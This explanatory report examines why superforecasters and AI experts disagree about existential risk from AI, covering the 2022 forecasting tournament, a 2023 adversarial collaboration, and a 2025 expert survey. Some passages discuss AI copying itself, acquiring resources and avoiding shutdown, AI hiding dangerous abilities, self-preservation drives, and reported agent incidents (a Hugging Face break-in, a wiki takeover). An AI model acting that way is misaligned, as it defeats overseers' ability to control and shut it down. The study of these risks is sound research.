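| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
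| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, which was higher than their estimate for AI, but thought they were about one-fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Their figures for natural and engineered diseases add up to 1.8% for catastrophe and 0.012% for extinction. The organisers asked about these diseases in a separate survey after the tournament because their funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information.

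Dividing a group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For superforecasters, this was about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. For AI experts, it was 25% for AI. The two groups therefore had fairly similar views of how an AI catastrophe would end, and mainly disagreed about whether one would happen.

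In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but the ratios for the two risks were similar. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median for nuclear war was 7.4 times. If the gap came from whether people see AI as a new species or a tool, we would expect it to be unusually large for AI, and by this measure it wasn't. Specialists may simply worry more about whatever they study, either because they know more about it or because worried people choose to study it.

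The two groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when, after the tournament, they divided a hypothetical $50 billion in a scenario where nothing had yet been spent on these dangers.

### How little the estimates moved

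At the start of the tournament, AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, those estimates had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

Even this change may not reflect persuasion. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropouts affected the final estimates much, but he agrees that they make it hard to measure how far people moved. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side "materially moved" the other.

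### Were the discussions any good?

In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who then put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, criticised the tournament's discussions. He thought that before the tournament many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside many other questions was probably too little time to absorb them.

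He relied heavily on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He wanted to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the tournament spread people's attention over 59 questions.

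Other participants complained too. In the comments on Hadshar's post, one recalled a forecaster whose estimate of how many humans would ever live in the future was below 100. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He thinks the participants still engaged more than such people had in earlier studies of these risks.

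Poor discussion could explain why the estimates stayed apart, but not why they were so far apart before the discussion began. If poor discussion kept them apart, a longer and more focused discussion should help, but the 2023 follow-up tried this with little effect. Alexander himself concluded that the disagreement was real. After reading the results, he lowered his own estimate only to 20–25%, noting that the experts and superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other.

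### Who counted as an expert

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. The organisers contacted universities, companies and think tanks, asked colleagues to share the invitation, and selected the experts from about 500 applicants. They also advertised on a forum for effective altruists, where *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

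This makes it hard to tell whether the experts gave higher estimates because they knew more about AI or because they belonged to a community that had worried about it for years. They may also have relied on the same earlier estimates. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that the tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%.

Selection could also have made the gap look too small. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, and three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks weren't real. If many people stayed out for these reasons, the tournament lost the most worried experts and the least worried superforecasters.

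### Could the rewards have lowered the estimates?

Alexander rejected the idea that the prizes favoured low estimates, even though nobody can collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. Most of the money was for other things, and survival until 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better estimate.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting others' answers. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy, and better than people paid for neither. In the tournament, people who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

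If the same skill helps people forecast the year 2100, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community that has discussed forecasts together for years. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People with unusual opinions who make this mistake will score badly even if they are right about AI.

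### Old records and recent trends

The groups agreed much more closely when they had a long record to work from. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. They also made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. So the experts weren't more pessimistic about everything.

AI has no comparable record, and participants drew on different parts of the past. One team's summary, quoted in Hadshar's companion post on timelines, describes the main difference as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Some forecasters focused on rapid progress in the latest models, while others focused on 75 years of failed promises about AI. McCluskey often encountered the second view, along with reminders that the internet had done less for economic growth than predicted.

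This is the closest the tournament comes to showing that framings influence estimates, but the comparison a person chose didn't determine their estimate. One team compared AI to a more capable species, with humans in the position of raccoons, and used the comparison to argue that extinction was unlikely. They thought an AI that attacked humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote communities in Papua New Guinea than humans have to exterminate the world's raccoons.

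### What the tournament can't show about framing

The organisers didn't ask participants what kind of thing they thought AI was, or describe it differently to different participants. The two groups also differed in training, social circle and forecasting experience, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a framing. Participants did compare AI to other things in their written explanations, but they may have chosen these comparisons afterwards to defend a number they already had.

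Tournament participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and disease. Karger suggests that an underlying belief about how fragile the world is could explain this. He also points out that someone might expect AI to make wars and engineered diseases more likely, and that belief alone would raise all three estimates.

A third possibility is that some people use larger numbers than others to mean "unlikely". The organisers tested this on members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%. After they saw a list of rare events with their true probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some of them picked the lowest number on the list, so the second answer isn't necessarily better. But if estimates of small probabilities are this unstable, people's habits with numbers could account for part of the correlation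 between risks, although nobody showed the list to the experts or superforecasters.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

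| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts predicted all four test results better than the superforecasters did. For example, they gave the olympiad result 3.7 times as high a probability. But multiplying the four ratios together as if they were independent would be wrong, because the same improvements in language models probably helped with every test.

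Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Do low estimates come from expecting slow change?

Superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than experts did and gave lower estimates of the risk. That fits the idea that people give low estimates because they assume the world changes slowly.

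Superforecasters also expected slower progress in climate technology than experts did, and there their forecasts were closer to the outcome. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Someone who expected slow change in general would seem to have good judgment about hydrogen but poor judgment about the mathematics olympiad.

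The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. Expecting slow change could still have strongly affected those estimates, because the accuracy score combines subjects where that expectation helped with subjects where it hurt. Comparing each person's risk estimate with their forecasts about AI alone would be a better test.

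Before the results came in, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Low estimates of AI risk therefore don't seem to come mainly from expecting AI to stall within a few years.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely about the distant future because nobody will soon prove them wrong. But, as in the dispute over *AI 2027*, ordinary extrapolation could produce the same pattern without bias.

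If expecting slow change does lower people's risk estimates, it probably does so because they expect slow change after very capable AI arrives, more than because they expect it to arrive late. The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2100, not far below the AI experts' 87%. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts gave 6% and 7%. The superforecasters' estimate tripled with the extra century and the experts' barely changed, as you would expect if superforecasters thought the danger would take longer to develop.

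Hadshar and the institute also use this survey to argue that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI. That is less certain, because the question, as they quote it, isn't limited to extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters' estimate for extinction from *any* cause, without assuming AGI, was already 1%.

Forecasts of economic growth should reveal expectations of slow change more directly. According to Karger, one of the tournament's sharpest disagreements was over whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters less than 3%, but only five AI experts had answered. Most of this apparent difference in worldview disappeared in the later survey, where 23 AI experts answered the same question and gave a median of 5%, compared with the superforecasters' 3%.

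The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and AI experts, again only five of them, put it at 9%.

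## Eight weeks of discussion between skeptics and concerned experts

After the 2022 tournament, which covered many subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the sources of their disagreement and the evidence that would settle it. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

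### Who took part

Each side had 11 people. The organisers recruited the skeptics from the tournament, choosing people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers wanted the concerned side to consist of people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone an alias, with initials from A to K for the skeptics and from P to Z for the concerned.

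The groups were less uniform than their names suggest. The least worried member of the concerned group initially put the risk at 4%, and the most worried skeptic put it at 3%. Several skeptics found their own estimates alarming. Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. In a collapse, either fewer than a million people would be alive or the world economy would produce less than $1 trillion a year, roughly 1% of its present output. AI counted as the cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without AI advances made after 2022, so a plague that terrorists designed with AI could qualify. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and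 economically active would not count as an existential catastrophe.

The skeptics first read essays that made the case for concern. Both groups then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for possible cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics had more reading to do, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

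### How far the estimates moved

The concerned group's median risk estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of this modest narrowing came from persuasion. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Another, who began at 65%, moved 10 percentage points to scenarios in which AI takes over without immediately wiping people out, and remained almost as worried about AI as before.

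Only one of the concerned experts cited evidence about a reference class. This person lowered their risk estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought.

Among the skeptics, five estimates rose and four fell, not counting one corrected typo. One skeptic raised a tiny estimate tenfold without learning anything new about AI. This person had seen about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, and expected any change to be upwards. By Bayes' rule, that meant the estimate was already too low.

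The two groups also disagreed about the chance of a less severe disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%. So their disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

Small changes of mind may be normal in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the 2023 participants mostly had each other's arguments to consider.

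### Did they understand each other?

The two sides still disagreed after 80 hours, although each knew the other's main arguments. At the end of the project, everyone listed the three best arguments for each side. The concerned described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing every human is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned were worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless.

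Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem. They call their evidence "moderate" at the beginning of their report and "strong" at the end, and "moderate" seems more accurate. They judged for themselves how well the summaries matched, instead of asking outsiders to guess which side had written each one. People can also summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group.

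### Which events would change their minds

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the organisers and participants thought up about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. They said how likely each event was and what their estimate of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what that estimate would have to be if the event didn't happen.

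The table gives each group's median answers. For comparison, the starting medians were 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: skeptics | Chance of event: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
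| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger than the first | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |

Some popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate at all if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if the US government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them, or if AI became a partisan issue.

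A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely. A war between AI systems and an army would change almost anyone's mind, but hardly anyone expects to see one by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer. They measured the change from an old probability *q* to a new one *p* with a formula known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

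D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The formula gives D, the improvement in accuracy to expect from replacing *q* with *p*, if *p* is right. Relative to its size in percentage points, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 18%, which matters when half the participants give tiny probabilities. The value of information is the average of D for a yes and D for a no, weighted by how likely each answer is.

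Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks a certain event has a 35% chance of happening. She will raise her risk estimate to 28% if it happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. That is about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

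By this measure, each person's own best question was worth 5.3% of a crystal ball for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. The skeptics would learn most from questions about superforecasters' opinions, deadly new technologies and AI interference in elections, while the concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment research and war. Research that reassured one group would therefore often leave the other's views unchanged.

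There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. After ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, the concerned gave a median estimate of 37% for existential risk if the disasters happened. After an hour on the same question, their median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Some evidently came to think that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting, but individual answers still ranged from 6% to 90%. People also don't necessarily know what will change their minds. The concerned tended to say that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI.

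### Blake, Yael and the dangerous abilities

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best available way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was best for only seven pairs.

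Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected reduction in disagreement the *value of discrimination*. To measure how far apart two people are, they add D(p, q) to D(q, p), so that neither person's view serves as the standard. They then take the current disagreement and subtract the disagreement they expect once the question is answered. A negative result means they expect the answer to drive the two people further apart.

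The main example is Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the three abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The last column in the table is recalculated from the published forecasts.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
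| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The average of the bottom two rows depends on how likely each one is, and Blake and Yael disagreed about that. The researchers combined their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds were 0.176 and Yael's were 0.460, so the combined odds are √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

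The published figure is 21.48. The mismatch seems to arise because the researchers measured the reduction in disagreement by KL divergence and then applied that percentage to the gap in points. By KL divergence, the expected disagreement falls from 0.493 to 0.466, a reduction of just over 5.3%, and the published reduction is 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives about 21.5, but the gap in points shrinks by only about 4.6%. The published figures for another pair, Riley and Claire, show the same mix-up. The error is small, and by either measure the best question the project found would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

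If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, and the gap between them would grow by almost 8 points. The gap is still expected to shrink, because evaluators probably won't find the abilities, in which case Yael will become a little less worried.

Whether to expect any narrowing depends on whose forecast you believe. On Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because Yael is more likely to be reassured than Yael expects. On Yael's own 31.5%, it is 22.7, the same as now. In general, learning whether an event happened can be expected to bring two people closer together, on average, only if they already disagreed about how likely it was. The groups did disagree about the near future, but the small reduction suggests that this accounted for little of their disagreement about 2100. Several cruxes together might account for more, but nobody asked participants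 how they would respond to combinations of events.

The same finding could also move people's estimates in opposite directions. Kim, a skeptic, would have raised an estimate of 0.02% to 5%, fearing an "AGI virus" that nobody could detect. Ume, one of the most worried participants, would have lowered an estimate of 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them, so one that openly demonstrated them would probably be friendly to humans.

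The question runs until 31 December 2030. By late 2026, AI agents had done things that resemble parts of it, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the takeover of the German-language wiki. Neither incident would be enough for a yes, which requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities in real or near-real conditions.

The third ability, avoiding deactivation, is also ambiguous. It could mean renting servers from several companies and replacing deleted copies, or it could mean breaking into secure computers and hiding there, which is much harder. James, a skeptic, objected that models might only barely pass the test. Blake and Eve suspected that safety organisations would be inclined to find what they were looking for. The groups could therefore argue about whether the event had happened before they discussed what it meant.

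### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen. Some participants didn't think AI having that much power would necessarily be bad.

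Skeptics expected a long delay partly because they thought the last tasks that needed people would be hard to automate, as happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would master physical work much later than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, while the concerned experts gave 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar reasons for expecting slow adoption.

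The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. The groups gave similar total probabilities for the next thousand years, but they expected these outcomes at different times.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
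| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned experts gave a 40% chance. The skeptics' column adds up to nearly 110% because each row is the median of a separate set of answers. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, close to the concerned experts' figure.

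The range of outcomes and the length of time both changed here, with different effects on the gap between the groups. The concerned group's final estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Including milder outcomes by the same date reduces the ratio to less than 5, and also extending the deadline by almost a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, including milder outcomes widens the gap from about 20 to 27, and extending the deadline then narrows it to 10.

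Definitions matter a great deal when estimates are compared as ratios, but they don't eliminate the disagreement about this century. Similar forecasts for 3023 are also weak evidence that the two groups view AI similarly. The groups may have had different disasters in mind. The skeptics gave a 4% probability to people using AI to make life miserable, for example by building a global surveillance state, while the concerned group gave it 2%.

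### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that participants' arguments about AI often turned into arguments about how the world works. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned experts more often started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species.

In an exchange about whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, Kim, a skeptic, argued from precedent, while Xander, from the concerned group, argued from a model of what causes growth. Kim pointed out that books helped people write and print more books, and that trucks delivered truck parts, yet neither process ran out of control. Xander replied that economic growth has mostly depended on how many people are available to invent things, and that a company could add digital researchers by building data centres instead of waiting about 20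 years for a new human generation. Another skeptic, Dean, disputed the details of Xander's argument, saying that data centres take years to build and that factories couldn't make enough chips.

The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in one year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The lowest answer in the concerned group was 15%, higher than any skeptic's. Across all 22 people, those who thought such growth more likely also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, with a correlation of 0.72. But the organisers had chosen two groups with very different risk estimates, so any belief that separated the groups would correlate strongly with those estimates. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, a broader set of AI experts had hardly differed from superforecasters on a similar question.

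The skeptics, who expected slower change, thought AI would do less harm this century than the concerned did, but also less good. The concerned gave a 38% chance that by 2100 people would have powerful AI and well-being above 8 out of 10 in the median country. The skeptics gave that outcome a 13.5% chance and were more inclined to expect a score between 4 and 8. For comparison, Bolivia, the median country for 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

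The groups also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps. Blake thought that theories about complex systems usually fail in practice, and mentioned the "population bomb", a prediction of mass starvation that didn't come true. Many of the concerned thought that careful reasoning is the best guide when something has no precedent. The table of possible cruxes shows how much this could matter. Both groups gave a 5% chance that experts would accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. If experts did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. By contrast, a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold.

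That comparison is slightly flawed, because the concerned side would choose the experts who judged the solution. A skeptic who ignored their verdict might distrust those experts rather than theory in general.

Like the concerned experts, skeptics reasoned in several steps about machines that didn't exist yet when it suited their case. Eve presented a technical argument that AI would never turn the world into paperclips. She argued that in practice engineers ask for many paperclips within a limited time and budget, and design the reward so that making ever more paperclips adds almost nothing to it. Wesley, one of the concerned experts, replied with a mathematical paper about power-seeking in systems with limited goals.

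These habits help explain why each side found the other's claim extraordinary. Neither side could easily give the other what it wanted, either. The skeptics wanted real examples, and the concerned experts wanted to know which step of their argument was wrong. The skeptics often answered that the distant future is hard to predict, which casts doubt on the whole argument without identifying a bad step.

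### Whose change of mind would matter

For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. The table shows how informative each question was, as a share of what the group would learn from knowing the outcome for certain.

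| Who changes their mind | Value to skeptics | Value to the concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates wouldn't have changed their own estimates either way. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their reasons for changing their minds might not persuade him. Riley, from the concerned group, would have gone from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, and to almost 34% if they didn't. The researchers probably wouldn't halve them, so this question was expected to push the groups further apart.

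These answers are weaker evidence that people trust their own side than they seem, because both questions asked about people moving towards the other group's position. Allies who start to agree with your opponents have probably seen something important, but you learn less when opponents start to agree with you, because you already thought you were right. A skeptic could respect alignment researchers and still barely change their own estimate if those researchers became less worried. To measure trust, the organisers would also have had to ask how skeptics would respond if alignment researchers doubled their estimates, and how the concerned would respond if superforecasters cut theirs.

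Trust in one's own group needn't be blind loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared by 2030, which is a sensible way to use people whose judgement you know. But it also means that two groups with different authorities could watch the same events and get different signals about what those events meant.

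### How good is the evidence for worldviews?

The researchers reached the worldview explanation partly by elimination. The groups seemed to understand each other, and the short-term questions explained little of the gap, so the cause appeared to be deeper. The researchers based their description of the worldviews on what participants wrote on the forum, said on calls and put in the final survey. They didn't give anyone a questionnaire about how fast the world changes or how far to trust theory, so they can't say how strongly these beliefs predict a person's estimate, or whether they predict it among people on the same side.

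The researchers also didn't test whether participants show the same habits when discussing other subjects, as they should if a worldview is responsible. The growth forecasts can't serve as this test, because participants expected AI to cause any growth that fast. The researchers list the test as something they would like to do next.

Recruitment also makes the disagreement hard to interpret. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters, who tend to work from base rates, while many of the concerned participants came through the professional network of a funder that already took AI risk seriously. If the groups reasoned differently, each may have picked up both its reasoning and its estimates from colleagues. Separating the influence of reasoning from that of colleagues would require recruiting alignment researchers with low estimates and superforecasters with high ones. The groups may also have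 differed in personality. The skeptics were better at meeting deadlines, which the study's researchers thought might be a sign of conscientiousness, though they didn't test for it.

The concerned may also have relied on theory because of the subject. Nobody has seen an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, so anyone who expects one has to explain step by step how that could happen, while doubters can point to a long history of predicted disasters that never happened. The two groups might swap methods on a question where the record looks alarming and the reassuring case depends on a long theoretical argument. Researchers could test this by giving both groups such a question. If the skeptics still preferred the record and the concerned still preferred theory, that would look much more like a difference in worldview.

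## Surveys of AI experts

Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldviews from what 22 participants wrote and said. With a survey, researchers can put the same statements to many more people and check which answers go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts and describes two worldviews among them: AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The survey supports a weaker conclusion than the claim that an expert's picture of AI shapes their view of the risk.

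### Nine statements about AI

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey.

To find out what experts disagree about, Field used 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field had the AI model Claude pick out the main objections and turned the top nine into statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

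| Statement, shortened | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
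| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then calculated the correlation between the answers to each pair of items. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated items, linking any two with a correlation of at least 0.25.

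People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that someone can always turn AIs off. These three statements form the tool cluster, while the statements about self-preservation and about researchers' concern form the agent cluster. People's wishes about AGI fitted the same pattern, with those who wanted it soon averaging 3.4 on the off-switch statement and those who never wanted it averaging 1.8.

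### What the two clusters measure

The network groups statements rather than people, so it doesn't show that the experts form separate camps. Taller people tend to weigh more, but people don't fall into two types, one tall and heavy and the other short and light. Field's experts could likewise range from relaxed to worried, with many in the middle. The survey doesn't report how many people belong to each camp.

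Explaining experts' low concern about risk by saying they belong to the tool cluster is also partly circular, because one of the cluster's three statements is that the risks are overstated. The agent cluster has the same problem, since one of its two statements is that researchers should be concerned. A fairer test uses only the correlation between expecting AIs without goals and thinking the risks are overstated. The two answers are correlated, but at 0.25, the minimum correlation counted as a link, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

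Field writes that people with the agent view find future AIs more comparable to a species than to tools, but none of the nine statements mentions a species. The closest is the one about self-preservation, and someone could agree with it for Russell's reason, that staying switched on helps with almost any objective. If the worried experts thought of AI as a kind of creature, we might expect them to be more concerned about its welfare too. But Field found that answers about welfare were only weakly related to the other beliefs.

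Framing also explains the differences between professions poorly, because safety researchers and academics disagreed much more about control and timing than about what kind of thing AI will be. They were furthest apart on whether the risks are overstated (1.70 points) and whether people can always turn AIs off (1.64), followed by whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.32). They differed by only 0.52 on whether AIs will be tools without goals and 0.36 on self-preservation.

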